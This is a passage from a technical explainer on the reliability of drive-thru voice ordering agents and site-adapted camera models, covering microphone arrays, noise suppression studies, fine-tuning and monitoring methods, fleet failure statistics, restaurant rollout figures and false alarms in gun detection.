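Moving the microphone from two meters to one meter from the driver raises the speech level by about 6 dB. At lunch, with a 50 dB background, that raises the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from 4 to 10 dB. In the room tests by Saini and colleagues, the mean word error rate (WER) was about half as high in the middle SNR band, which includes 10 dB, as in the low band, which includes 4 dB. That drop is twice as large as the one between the middle and high bands, so a closer microphone probably helps most at the noisiest sites. Saini and colleagues think that noise begins to mask the quiet consonants at low SNR, though they inferred this from the errors rather than measuring it.

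A solid screen between the post and the road can block sound traveling directly from a bus to the microphone, but the screen shouldn't stand where it creates a delayed echo of the driver's voice. A foam cover reduces wind noise, and a microphone that picks up less sound from behind can face away from the crosswalk signal.

The cheap repairs for a camera are cleaning the lens, tightening the bracket, fitting a hood to block low sun, and adding a lamp. Four times as much light lets the camera cut its exposure time from 1/30 to 1/120 second. In the earlier example of a car crossing the view at 2 meters per second, the shorter exposure reduces the blur from almost 11 pixels to under 3.

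A second sensor can detect cars that the camera misses because of glare. If the camera misses 32% of waiting cars and a wire loop in the pavement misses 5%, a system that accepts a report from either would miss only 1.6%, provided the misses are independent. It would also greet an empty lane more often, because a false report from either sensor would trigger a greeting.

### How a microphone array works

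An array of microphones can favor sound from one direction. In the simplest method, *delay-and-sum*, software shifts each signal so that the copies of the driver's voice line up, then averages them:

x̂(t) = (1/K) × Σ x_k(t + τ_k)

K is the number of microphones, x_k is the signal at microphone k, and τ_k is how much later the voice arrives there than at the first microphone.

Suppose two microphones stand 17 centimeters apart, in line with the driver. The voice reaches the farther one about half a millisecond later, while noise from a bus off to the side reaches both together. Shifting one signal to align the voice therefore puts the two copies of the noise half a millisecond apart. Noise at 1,000 Hz repeats every millisecond, so its copies are half a cycle apart and cancel when the signals are added. At 2,000 Hz they are a full cycle apart, and the noise gets through at full strength. At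 100 Hz they are only a twentieth of a cycle apart, so a low engine rumble falls by about 0.1 dB.

Adding microphones improves the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), with diminishing returns. *Array gain and reduction of self-noise* (Grythe, 2015) derives the gain for noise that is unrelated from one microphone to the next. With M microphones, summing the aligned signals multiplies speech power by M² but noise power by only M, so the SNR improves by 10 · log₁₀(M) dB, or 6 dB for four microphones and 9 dB for eight. This roughly applies to wind noise. Every microphone picks up the same sound from a bus, so the benefit there depends on the bus's direction. Similarly, an array pointed at the driver can do little about a person talking directly behind the car.

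Aalto University's textbook chapter *Multi-channel speech enhancement and beamforming* treats delay-and-sum beamforming only as a teaching example, partly because it is sensitive to errors in the delays. At a drive-thru, the voice of a driver who sits in a tall pickup or stops short would come from a direction the delays weren't set for, so a practical array has to keep estimating where the voice is.

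*Data-independent Beamforming for End-to-end Multichannel Multi-speaker ASR* (2025) reports one test in which word error rate fell from 14.82% to 12.27% with four microphones and to 10.53% with eight. The recognizers were trained on array output, so adding an array to an existing recognizer may reduce errors less.

### Echo cancellation

The agent's own loudspeaker may be the loudest thing at the microphone. *Echo cancellation* works because the device knows exactly what it is playing. Software estimates how that sound changes on its way from the loudspeaker to the microphone and subtracts the result:

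e(t) = y(t) − (ĥ * u)(t)

Here y is the microphone signal, u is the loudspeaker signal and ĥ is the estimated path between them.

In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, Fela and Mowlaee (2026) measured how often sound from a loudspeaker changed the apparent purpose of 2,974 recorded voice commands. A language model sorted each transcript into one of 77 purposes, such as booking a train ticket, and they compared its choice with the one it made for the clean recording. When the loudspeaker was at least as loud as the person, the purpose changed for 83.6% of the commands, mostly because the speech recognizer, Whisper, transcribed the loudspeaker instead. An echo canceller reduced this to 40.4%.

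That is still far too many for taking orders, so the installer should also turn the loudspeaker down or move it away from the microphone. Echo cancellation can't remove a crosswalk message, because the device has no copy of the original to subtract.

### Noise suppression can make recognition worse

*Noise suppression* tries to remove everything except speech. Several studies found that it harmed modern recognizers, even though it seems like the obvious repair for a noisy lane.

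Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, added several kinds of noise to 500 recordings of mock medical consultations and ran four recognizers with and without the noise suppressor MetricGAN+. Suppression increased errors in all 40 combinations of recognizer and condition, including those without added noise, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The table gives results for hospital background noise at an SNR of 10 dB, using their version of WER, which ignores differences such as "5mg" versus "five mg".

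| Recognizer | Noisy sound | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% |

Fela and Mowlaee found that the damage also affects what an assistant does. Noise at 10 dB changed the purpose of 13.5% of commands, and suppressing the noise raised this to 31.8%. In one case, "Recommend a movie for me" became "Thank you." Their recordings were hard to recognize, with about half the words wrong even without added noise, but harmful changes outnumbered corrections by more than seven to one. They also tested software that removes room echo, and it changed the purpose of 10.8% of commands. They didn't test the same echoing speech untreated, so this result doesn't show whether the software helps.

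Both studies used MetricGAN+, which its developers trained to raise a score for how good speech sounds to people, so they don't prove that every suppressor harms recognition. But *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) also reports harm with a different tool, SAM-Audio. Suppressors probably do harm because they delete faint parts of speech that recognizers still use, as *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (2026) discusses. The size of the effect depends on the recognizer.

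Noise suppression can help if it is designed for speech recognition. The software in *Parallel Time-Band Mixing with Learned Observation-Adding for Robust ASR Front-Ends* (2026) lowers Whisper's errors by mixing some of the original noisy sound back into the cleaned version, which works better than using the cleaned sound alone. An installer should save recordings with suppression off, then run them through the recognizer with and without it. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that a computer's operating system often applies suppression by default, so a site may be using it without anyone having chosen it.

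### Removing other people's voices

Noise suppressors keep a passer-by's voice because it is speech, while a *voice isolator* is meant to keep only one person's voice. Zolkepli (2026), in *The Voice on the Line*, compared the two on nine test sets of meetings and calls, most of which included other people talking. The average error rate was 46.76% with no processing, 38.81% with a noise suppressor and 14.77% with Zolkepli's isolator.

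As a side effect, the isolator sometimes deleted the caller's speech. This left it with an error rate of 5.58% on clean calls with nobody else talking, compared with 2.92% for a rival isolator and 2.07% for the noise remover. An earlier version removed 23% of the caller's speech in the first three seconds because its training data had no clips that started mid-speech. Training on such clips partly fixed the problem.

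At a drive-thru, a voice isolator could stop the agent from adding items ordered in the next lane, but it could also filter out a passenger who is legitimately adding to the order. Zolkepli's isolator learns the caller's voice from the loudest three seconds so far, which works for a headset. At a speaker post, the loudest three seconds might come from someone shouting on the sidewalk. The retest should therefore include quiet, lone drivers as well as bystanders.

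### Changing settings before changing the model

Limiting the possible answers can help a great deal without any training. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* introduced the StreamTrap benchmark in March 2026. At ten of the benchmark's wildlife cameras, the unadapted model averaged 82.5% when choosing from a list of the species at each camera, but 37.8% when choosing among all 1,096 species in the benchmark. A restaurant can likewise give its agent only the items sold at that location that day.

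Thresholds can also differ by site. In the earlier example of a suburban lot with few cars, the detector made 68 correct reports and 76 false ones in 2,000 pictures. Suppose that with a higher threshold it catches 60% of cars and wrongly reports a car in 1% of empty pictures. It would then make 60 correct reports and 19 false ones, so about three-quarters of its reports would be right. The eight extra misses may not matter if the camera checks the lane every second.

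### Training on simulated conditions

If changing the settings isn't enough, developers can train the model on a wider range of conditions. For *Mega-ASR* (May 2026), Xie, Pang and colleagues simulated seven problems: noise, distance, obstruction, echo, recording faults, electronic distortion and gaps in transmission. They combined these in 54 plausible ways to make 2.4 million clips. They then trained an existing recognizer, Qwen3-ASR, on progressively harder clips, leaving out any with a word error rate (WER) above 70%. In the final stage, they rewarded the model mainly for correct words when WER was below 30%, and mainly for the overall structure of the sentence when it was 30% or more.

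| Test | Qwen3-ASR | Mega-ASR | Mega-ASR with a router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three noisy benchmarks | 7.93% | 6.70% | 6.76% |
| Speech as loud as the noise (0 dB) | 23.97% | 19.80% | 19.80% |
| Clear audiobook speech | 1.62% | 1.78% | 1.63% |
| Recordings of European Parliament speeches, English | 6.25% | 7.44% | 6.26% |

Errors on noisy speech fell by about 15% relative to the original model. The paper's headline figure of over 30% comes from comparisons with other systems. On recordings with several real problems at once, the gain over Qwen3-ASR was 17%. These gains are useful, but probably smaller than the gain from moving a badly placed microphone.

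Training on damaged sound also made recognition of some clean speech slightly worse. Xie and colleagues therefore added a router, a small classifier that sends each recording to the original model or the retrained one. The router recovered almost all of the loss on clean speech and kept almost all of the gain on noisy speech. Without it, retraining could improve speech recognition in a chain's loud shops but worsen it in the quiet ones.

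### Adapting a wildlife camera with its own backgrounds

Fine-tuning on data from one site is more precise than broad training, but a new site has few examples of the things the model must recognize. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models* (Rastikerdar and Guan, 2024) describes WildFiT, which makes its own examples to address this shortage.

A small model trained on pictures from 154 camera locations in the Serengeti scored 78.8% on new pictures from those locations. At three locations outside the training set, it scored 66.4%, 19.3% and 66.3%, drops of 12 to 60 points. In a separate test at the same three locations, accuracy fell by a further 9 to 29 points over time.

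WildFiT stores cutouts of animals from the original training pictures. At a new site, it pastes them onto empty backgrounds from the local camera and trains on the results, so it has correct labels without waiting for an animal to walk past. It places each animal at a plausible height in the picture, groups herd animals and puts nocturnal ones in night scenes.

The camera also monitors changes in the background and in the mix of species it reports. When it detects a change, it tests the current model on freshly pasted pictures and retrains the model only if accuracy has fallen. At one site, it ran this check nearly 1,000 times in 37 days and retrained the model seven times.

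A version that also used the original training images raised average accuracy at 27 unseen locations from 70.0% to 90.5%, with gains at individual sites ranging from 1 to 95 points. The next table compares ways of adapting a model during use on three image datasets.

| Training data at the new site | Serengeti S1 | Serengeti S4 | Enonkishu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real animals, labeled by the model itself | 55.4% | 58.3% | 39.3% |
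| Real animals, correctly labeled | 66.0% | 71.3% | 53.1% |
| Pasted animals, one update | 79.8% | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Pasted animals, repeated updates | 91.6% | 88.9% | 76.2% |

Training on correctly labeled pictures did worse than training on pasted animals because there were few real pictures and some species hadn't appeared yet. Labels could still work much better at a site with plenty of examples of every species. WildFiT also started from a small model with limited training, which left a lot of room to improve.

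A chain could similarly paste cars onto pictures of an empty lane, or mix recorded orders with a shop's own noise. Pasted cars won't reproduce headlight glare or shadows, so the final test still needs real cars.

### Site adaptation at 546 cameras

StreamTrap shows how site-specific training can go wrong. It covers 546 wildlife cameras, each with at least 1,000 usable pictures over six months or more. The researchers divide each camera's pictures into periods of about 30 days, then train on the periods up to a given date and test on the next one, as an installer would have to. The score is the average accuracy across species.

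Without local training, the starting model, BioCLIP 2, averaged 84.3% overall and 75.8% on 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of scores. Ordinary fine-tuning on each camera's past pictures lowered the 20-camera average to 53.2%.

Fine-tuning had problems partly because conditions kept changing. But even when the researchers removed that difficulty by training on labeled pictures from every period, the fine-tuned model did worse than the unadapted one at 214 of the 546 cameras. The two most common species made up about 71% of the pictures at an average camera, and the model learned to favor them.

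The researchers' improved method makes two changes. It freezes the original model and trains only small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA. It also adjusts the training loss for how common each species is:

loss = −log [n_y · exp(s_y) / Σ n_c · exp(s_c)]

Here n_c is the number of training pictures of species c, s_c is the model's score for that species, and y is the correct species. With 900 pictures of deer and 100 of hares, equal scores give deer a 90% probability during training, so the model has to learn to score hares higher to identify them correctly. When the model is in use, the counts are left out of the calculation, but it still gives hares the higher scores it learned.

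Neither LoRA nor the adjusted loss helped much alone. On 20 cameras, with labels from every period, accuracy was 85.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, 86.0% with LoRA, 85.1% with the adjusted loss and 90.3% with both. In the realistic test, which used only past pictures, the combination raised average accuracy from the unadapted model's 75.8% to 82.2%.

The adapted model still did worse than the unadapted one at 72 cameras. The study describes 48 of these as losing at most 5 points and 22 as losing more, which leaves two unaccounted for. It gives two main causes for the 22 larger losses:

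- At 16 cameras, which lost 5 to 10 points, many pictures were blurred, badly exposed or noisy. Training on them seems to have misled the adapted model.
- At six cameras, which lost more than 10 points, the training and test pictures differed sharply. For example, one set could be mostly daytime and the other mostly night.

The researchers based these explanations on inspecting the pictures and didn't test them by removing the poor pictures and retraining. The 72 cameras come from the favorable test, which used labels from every period. An installer has only past data and could see losses at more sites.

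Adapted models can also become worse at recognizing rare classes. When the test at ten cameras included species with fewer than ten pictures in a period, the model trained on all periods scored 66.8%, compared with 73.1% for the unadapted model. Similarly, a drive-thru agent tuned on a month of orders could get better at recognizing coffee orders but worse at recognizing an item that customers order once a week.

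One possible remedy is to blend the old and new models by averaging their weights. At 50 cameras, this raised accuracy from 79.8% to 83.2%. But the researchers chose the best blend after seeing the future test results, so a site would probably gain less.

### Adaptation during use without labels

Some systems keep adjusting themselves as new inputs arrive, with nobody supplying correct answers. *Entropy minimization*, described in *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), changes a few of the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident. It reduces

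H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to answer c. If a recognizer gives "coffee" 60% and "toffee" 40%, H is 0.67. If an update moves these to 90% and 10%, H falls to 0.33.

The formula doesn't include the right answer, so H falls just as much even if the driver actually said "toffee". The update then makes the same mistake more likely on the next unclear order, and the system grows more confident as it gets worse. In an extreme case, it gives the same answer to everything with complete certainty, which has an entropy of zero.

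*Pseudo-labeling* trains the model on its own answers as if they were correct. The answers often come from a second copy of the model that changes more slowly, so a few bad orders have little effect. A persistent error can still spread to both copies. In the WildFiT tests on Serengeti S4, training on the model's own labels gave 58.3%, while the model with no adaptation averaged 70.0% at the same locations.

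The method can help when the model is already mostly right. In *SLM-TTA* (2025), entropy minimization reduced word error rate by a relative 6.41% and pseudo-labeling by 4.01%. The larger reduction would lower an error rate of 20% to about 18.7%. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes a speech method designed to prevent collapse during continual adaptation. But according to the survey, most speech methods need a lot of memory, which could be a problem for a device in a speaker post.

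For a gain that small, a chain would usually do better to leave this feature off. A chain that does use it should return to the original model after each order, or regularly test the adapted model on labeled recordings and undo any update that lowers the score.

### One shared model or many local ones

Site-specific training helps most where the shared model is weak. Among StreamTrap's 20 cameras, the improved method with labels from every period added 1 point at a camera that already scored 97.7%, and almost 38 points at one that scored 55.8%. Two hundred local models would also mean maintaining 200 sets of training data and rebuilding every model whenever the vendor releases a new version.

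A shared model is easier to maintain, but an update can raise average performance while making some sites worse. If 180 shops improve by 2 points and 20 get worse by 10, the average across all 200 rises by 0.8 points, and a report of the average alone would make the update look like a success.

The chain should probably use one shared model with local settings for thresholds and menu items, and train a small add-on only for sites that fail without it. Before each update, the chain can run saved recordings from every shop through the old and new versions. Shops whose scores fall keep the old version until someone finds the cause. The chain should then install the update at a few shops of each type before the rest, because saved recordings don't show how customers react to the new agent.

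### What to log without labels

After a repair, the site retakes its acceptance test with new orders. From then on, the system can record signs of change automatically:

- background noise, speech level and clipping for each hour
- empty transcripts, repeated questions, canceled orders and handovers
- the agent's confidence and the number of items per order
- picture brightness and sharpness, and the position of a fixed mark such as the corner of a building
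- cars reported by the camera compared with orders at the till

If the fixed mark moves in the picture, the camera has moved. Most of the other signs can't show whether orders are right. Fela and Mowlaee found almost no correlation (−0.068) between changed purposes and a sound-quality score that needs no clean reference. Other scores that do need a clean reference could separate good processing from bad overall, but were poor at identifying which recordings would fail.

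StreamTrap also tested whether a drop in confidence could show when to retrain. In a test with equal numbers of cases where an update would help and cases where it would hurt, rules based on confidence or on changes in the pictures made the right choice only 47% to 48% of the time, no better than chance. WildFiT did better by testing the model on pictures with known labels before retraining. Logs are therefore best used to decide when to check a site, and labeled examples to decide whether to update its model.

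### A small labeled sample each month

Each month, a checker can listen to 30 randomly chosen orders per shop and compare them with the order records. Checking only complaints or handovers would miss wrong orders that nobody noticed.

Suppose the chain investigates any shop with six or more wrong orders out of 30. A shop that gets 92% right has about a 3% chance of reaching that limit, so 200 such shops would produce around six false alarms a month. If a shop has fallen to 80%, the check has a 57% chance of catching it in the first month and a 92% chance within three. If it has fallen only to 85%, the chance in a given month is 29%.

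### A control chart for handovers

Handover data is available for every order, so it can reveal a change sooner. A *control chart* compares each week's rate with the range expected from chance.

Suppose a shop takes 400 orders a week, and 10% led to a handover during a long period when its labeled checks were good. The standard deviation expected from chance is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points

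The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average, here 5.5% and 14.5%. Roadworks begin outside the shop in week 5.

| Week | Handovers | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 10.3% | Within limits |
| 2 | 37 | 9.3% | Within limits |
| 3 | 44 | 11.0% | Within limits |
| 4 | 39 | 9.8% | Within limits |
| 5 | 52 | 13.0% | Within limits |
| 6 | 63 | 15.8% | Above the limit: investigate |

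The manager shouldn't change anything after week 5 based on the chart alone, because a good shop will sometimes reach 13% by luck. Week 6 is much harder to explain by luck. The cause could still be a new employee who takes over too readily, so the next step is to listen to that week's orders.

If the true rate rises to 16%, the chart has about a 77% chance of showing it in any one week. If it rises only to 13%, that chance is about 17%, and detection takes six weeks on average. A second rule, which calls for an investigation when the weekly rate stays on the same side of the average for eight weeks in a row, helps with slow changes.

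A rate below 5.5% also needs checking, since a low handover rate can hide wrong orders.

The formula assumes that only chance makes weeks differ, but weather and holidays add variation at most shops. If the rates in the good period varied by 2.5 points instead of 1.5, the chain should use limits of 2.5% and 17.5%. Week 6 would then no longer trigger an alarm, so the labeled sample would matter more.

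### Events that call for a retest

Some changes are foreseeable, and the chain shouldn't wait for a chart to react to them.

| Event | What may have changed | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | Noise, traffic routes, temporary crosswalk signals | Orders at the busiest hours, with the signals sounding |
| New season | Sun angle, leaves, snow, wind | Camera pictures at dawn, dusk and night, and speech on windy days |
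| Moved or replaced equipment | Distance, aim, array delays, detection zones | A short live test of speech and car detection |
| New menu or second lane | Likely answers and nearby orders | New items, and different orders in both lanes at once |
| Model update | Accuracy, number formats, meaning of confidence scores | Saved recordings from every shop, then live orders at each type of shop |

A vendor may also change a hosted recognizer without telling its customers. Replaying the same 50 recordings every night can reveal this. If the transcripts suddenly differ by more than they normally do between runs, the software has changed, because current conditions at the site don't affect the recordings.

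## How reliability adds up across hundreds of sites

A voice agent that fails on one order in fifty produces thousands of failures a week across a fleet, though it may seem dependable to the manager of a single restaurant. Bojangles, a US chicken chain, has an agent called Bo-Linda at nearly 500 restaurants. It handles more than a million orders a week with a success rate of "98%, or better", according to QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026).

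Taking those figures as exactly one million orders, 500 restaurants and 98%:

1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 unsuccessful orders a week

20,000 / 500 = 40 per restaurant, or about six a day

Bojangles' order volume is at least plausible. The supplier, Hi Auto, reports more than 100 million orders a year from over 1,000 stores, so Bojangles would account for about half of each.

Rare faults also become routine at this volume. A fault that affects one order in a million would occur about once a week somewhere in the fleet, but a pilot of 2,000 orders would have only a 0.2% chance of including it.

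### Why the spread between restaurants matters

The figure of 40 failures a week applies to every restaurant only if they all have the same success rate. These three fleets each have 500 restaurants, 2,000 orders a week per restaurant, and an overall success rate of 98%.

| Fleet | Most restaurants | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 500 with 40 failures a week (98% success) | None |
| Some weak sites | 450 with 20 failures (99%) | 50 with 220 failures (89%) |
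| A few very bad sites | 475 with 10 failures (99.5%) | 25 with 610 failures (69.5%) |

A customer who orders once a week would have about one failed order a year in the even fleet, and about 16 at one of the very bad sites in the last fleet.

The best repair plan also differs. In the last fleet, 25 restaurants cause about three-quarters of the failures, so the chain should send technicians there. In the even fleet, visiting 25 restaurants would prevent few failures, so the chain should ask its supplier for a better model.

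The published Bojangles figures don't include results by restaurant, so nobody outside the company can tell which fleet the chain resembles. They also don't define success, which could mean that the agent finished without help, that it recorded the right order, or that the customer got the right food.

### One restaurant failing, or all of them at once

Suppose each of the 500 restaurants has a 0.1% chance of losing its voice agent on any given day. An average of 0.5 restaurants are out of service per day whether the cause is a local fault, such as a broken microphone, or a fault in software that every restaurant uses, such as a bad update. Local faults usually affect one restaurant at a time, about once every two days, while a shared software fault affects all 500 at once, about once every 1,000 days.

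| | Independent local faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average restaurants out per day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Days with no outage | 61% | 99.9% |
| Restaurants out on the worst day in ten years | Probably 4 or 5 | Probably all 500 |

Both fleets can have 99.9% availability, but staff in the fleet with the shared fault would have to take about 143,000 orders in one day.

Real faults often fall between these extremes. An update might harm recognition only at loud sites, or only at restaurants with two lanes. For N sites that each fail with probability p, the variance in the number that fail on the same day is

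N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between failures at any two sites. The term in square brackets is the design effect from the sampling calculations. With 500 restaurants, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about six times as large.

An update can also make the agent slightly worse without stopping it. If success falls from 98% to 97.5%, each restaurant has one or two more failures a day, which a manager would probably put down to a bad day. Across the fleet, that adds 5,000 failures a week. The weekly total typically varies by only about 140 by chance, so someone looking at the whole fleet could spot the change quickly if the failures are logged.

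A problem at one restaurant, by contrast, is obvious at that site but hard to see across the fleet. If the restaurant's success rate falls from 98% to 80%, it has 360 more failures a week, which adds less than 2% to the fleet's total. The chain therefore needs the site-level handover charts as well as a fleet-wide one.

Trying an update at a few restaurants of each type first limits how many orders fail if the update is bad. If an update lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points, running it for a week causes 30,000 extra failed orders at all 500 restaurants, compared with 1,500 at 25 restaurants.

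Restaurants in different chains can share a fault too. Bo-Linda relies on Hi Auto's software, which other chains also use, and on a connection to Global Payments' ordering and payment system. QSR Web reports that the companies upgraded this connection to reduce delays and reliability problems as voice ordering spreads. A fault in either company's system could affect many restaurants, even if each one passed its acceptance test.

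### The restaurant rollouts so far

McDonald's began testing an automated order taker with IBM at about 100 restaurants in 2021 and announced in June 2024 that it would end the test. Nation's Restaurant News cites a 2022 report by BTIG, a financial firm, that put the system's accuracy in the low 80% range. McDonald's wanted at least 95% before expanding, so the system made errors three or four times as often as the target allowed.

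Two people familiar with the test told CNBC that the system had trouble with accents and dialects, among other challenges, according to NBC Miami's *AI drive-thru ordering is on the rise*. The article also predicts that restaurants near noisy highways will wait longer for the technology to work well, but it doesn't attribute McDonald's problems to noise. IBM defended its system as fast and accurate even in very demanding conditions, and McDonald's said the work had given it confidence in voice ordering.

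Trouble with accents can still produce between-site variation, since customers in one town may speak differently from those in another.

Taco Bell expanded much further. It had voice ordering at about 100 restaurants in 2024, according to FER's *Taco Bell Expands Voice AI at US Drive-Thrus*, and at more than 500 by August 2025. By then it was reconsidering how to divide tasks between the agent and staff. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch* describes complaints about glitches and pranks such as an order for 18,000 cups of water.

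If a prank like that works on the agent at one restaurant, it will probably work at every restaurant with the same software, and customers can spread it online. The chain can also fix the weakness at every site by setting a maximum quantity for the whole fleet.

Taco Bell kept expanding its use of the agent despite the doubts, and Revell reported that it was at more than 890 restaurants by July 2026. The supplier says that ordering is at least as fast as before, and FER reports that restaurants with voice AI keep their employees longer. Neither result measures how often orders are wrong. The difference in staff turnover could also predate the agent, if Taco Bell installed it first at better-run restaurants.

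Other chains are expanding too. Wendy's has used its FreshAI system since 2023, and McDonald's introduced a new system called ArchIQ in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). McDonald's plans to start its US rollout in 2027 and says ArchIQ's voice agent is more than 90% accurate, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show whether the agent would meet the 95% target from the IBM test.

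ArchIQ also weighs bags before they leave the window. This could catch a burger the kitchen forgot, but it probably wouldn't catch an order the agent misheard. If the agent records "fifty nuggets" instead of "fifteen", a bag of fifty will match the expected weight.

Checkers and Rally's uses voice AI for 1.1 million orders a month and plans to have it at more than 360 drive-thrus by the end of March 2027. PYMNTS reports that the share of orders needing crew help has halved since January 2026. This is hard to interpret without the starting rate, because the share could have fallen from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%.

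### What mystery shoppers found

Most of these figures come from the chains or their suppliers. Intouch Insight, a company that sends shoppers to restaurants unannounced, provides independent figures in its *2025 Annual Emerging Experiences* (2025), *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) and *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026). Each included 120 visits to restaurants with voice AI, 40 per chain.

| | January 2025 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
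|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | Bojangles, Taco Bell, Wendy's | Three chains | Burger King, Taco Bell, Wendy's |
| AI finished the order | 89 visits (74%) | 72% | 77 visits (64%) |
| AI started, staff stepped in | 26 visits (22%) | 21% | 15 visits (13%) |
| Remaining visits | 5 (4%) | 7%, where AI only greeted the customer | 28 (23%), where AI took no part of the order |
| Accurate orders | 83% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
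| Accuracy in the comparison study | 89% | 87% | 89.3% |

Intouch counts an order as accurate only if the restaurant filled it correctly and completely, so its accuracy rates measure the performance of the whole restaurant, including the kitchen. If the agent records "no onions" and the cook adds them anyway, the order counts as wrong.

The improvement to 90.8% in 2026 has another complication. Since the number of accurate orders must be a whole number, it's possible to work out which visits the percentage covers:

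- 109 of 120 visits is 90.8%.
- Of the 92 visits where AI took part, 83 would be 90.2% and 84 would be 91.3%.
- Of the 77 orders AI finished, 69 would be 89.6% and 70 would be 90.9%.

The reported accuracy figure is consistent only with a total of all 120 visits. The reported satisfaction rate of 94.2% also matches 113 of 120. The accuracy figure therefore almost certainly includes 28 orders that staff took entirely and 15 that they helped with, but Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) describes all 120 as orders where an AI assistant replaced the crew member.

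Eleven of the 120 orders were inaccurate. If AI had finished all 11, its accuracy would be 66 of 77, or 85.7%. If staff had finished all 11, the AI's accuracy would be 100%. The published figures can't narrow that range.

The rise from 2025 is also uncertain. An accuracy of 82.5% is 99 of 120 visits, so the gain is 8.3 percentage points:

8.3 ± 1.96 × √(0.908 × 0.092 / 120 + 0.825 × 0.175 / 120) × 100 = 8.3 ± 8.5 points

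The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 17 points, so some improvement is likely, but its size is unclear. This formula accounts only for random variation.

A different mix of chains could explain part of the gain. In January 2025, Taco Bell got 93% of orders right, Wendy's 80% and Bojangles 78%. Replacing Bojangles with a chain that performed like the average of the other two would have raised the overall rate by about 3 percentage points without any change in the technology.

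In 2024, Intouch Insight reported 95% accuracy when shoppers believed they were talking to voice AI. The sequence of 95%, 82.5% and 90.8% seems to reflect small samples and changing methods more than a steady trend.

The studies provide even less information about differences between sites. Forty visits to a chain with hundreds of restaurants can give a rough average, but most restaurants go unvisited, so the visits can't show which ones are bad. The studies do show that installation figures can overstate use. On 28 of the 120 visits in 2026, AI took no part of the order, even though Intouch had chosen restaurants reported to use it. The agent might have been switched off, or staff might have taken over at busy times.

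### Conflicting completion and intervention rates

PYMNTS gives a much lower completion rate for the 2026 visits. Citing *QSR Magazine*, it reports that AI completed 40% of orders without employee help at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, double the rate a year earlier.

AI completed 77 orders in Intouch's study, which is 64% of all 120 visits, or 84% of the 92 in which AI took part. A 40% rate would mean AI completed only 48 of the 120, or 37 of the 92. The trend also conflicts, because the share of orders completed by AI in Intouch's data fell from 72% to 64% between the two summers.

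A stricter definition might explain the difference. Intouch's study page lists "Automation vs. true AI ordering" as one of its comparisons, so the 40% might exclude some automated orders that the 77 include. This is a guess that can't be checked against the published numbers. Until someone explains the 40%, a buyer should use the counts, because they give both the numerator and the denominator.

The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new* reports that staff intervened in 3% of visits at Bojangles, 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's. With 40 visits per chain, those rates equal about 1, 12 and 13 visits, which add up to Intouch's total of 26.

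The Next Web presents the difference as a sign that Hi Auto's technology is more mature, but leaves out the accuracy results. Bojangles had the fewest interventions but also the lowest accuracy. Intouch Insight's *Can a Voice AI Drive-Thru Become Your Best Order Taker?* notes this contrast without naming the chain.

| January 2025 | Visits where staff stepped in | Accurate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 1 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
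| Taco Bell | 12 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Wendy's | 13 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

The gap in interventions between Bojangles and the others is unlikely to be due to chance. The accuracy gap between Bojangles and Taco Bell could be, and kitchen mistakes may account for some of it. Still, staff didn't step in at the speaker on at least eight of the nine inaccurate Bojangles orders.

This also suggests that Bojangles may be counting completed orders rather than correct ones in its 98% figure. The figure is close to the share of Bojangles visits without an intervention (39 of 40) and far from the share of accurate orders (31 of 40). This isn't proof, because the agent may have improved a lot since January 2025, so a prospective buyer should ask which orders the figure counts.

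### Why false alarms dominate when real events are rare

Restaurants have plenty of orders to learn from, but a gun-detection camera may never record a gun. It still analyzes images all day, and any of them could trigger a false alarm.

Suppose a school district has 5,000 cameras and each produces only one false alarm every five years. The district gets 1,000 false alarms a year, or between five and six per school day. Suppose also that a real gun comes into view twice a year and the system detects 90% of them. The share of alarms that are real is

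d × R / (d × R + f × N) = 0.9 × 2 / (0.9 × 2 + 0.2 × 5,000) ≈ 0.18%

where d is the share of real guns detected, R is the number that come into view each year, f is the number of false alarms per camera per year, and N is the number of cameras. Only about one alarm in 560 is real.

If the district doubles the number of cameras in the same schools, it gets about twice as many false alarms but probably few additional real ones, so an even smaller share of alarms is real. If it instead doubles the number of schools, and the new ones have similar risks, the share stays about the same, but staff have about twice as many false alarms to deal with.

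Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers dismiss 95% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 50 false alarms a year remain, and about one in 29 of the remaining alarms is real. For half the alarms to be real without review, each camera would have to average only about one false alarm every 2,800 years.

The district can measure its false-alarm rate within weeks, but real events are too rare to measure the detection rate the same way. After five years, there might have been ten. Even if the system detected nine of them, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The district therefore has to run staged tests with replica guns, and it has to run them at each school because one blocked camera can cause a miss.

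### Gunshot detectors in New York City

ShotSpotter, a system sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to detect gunfire. It estimates where the sound came from by comparing when it reached each microphone, and the company's reviewers listen to the recording before police receive an alert.

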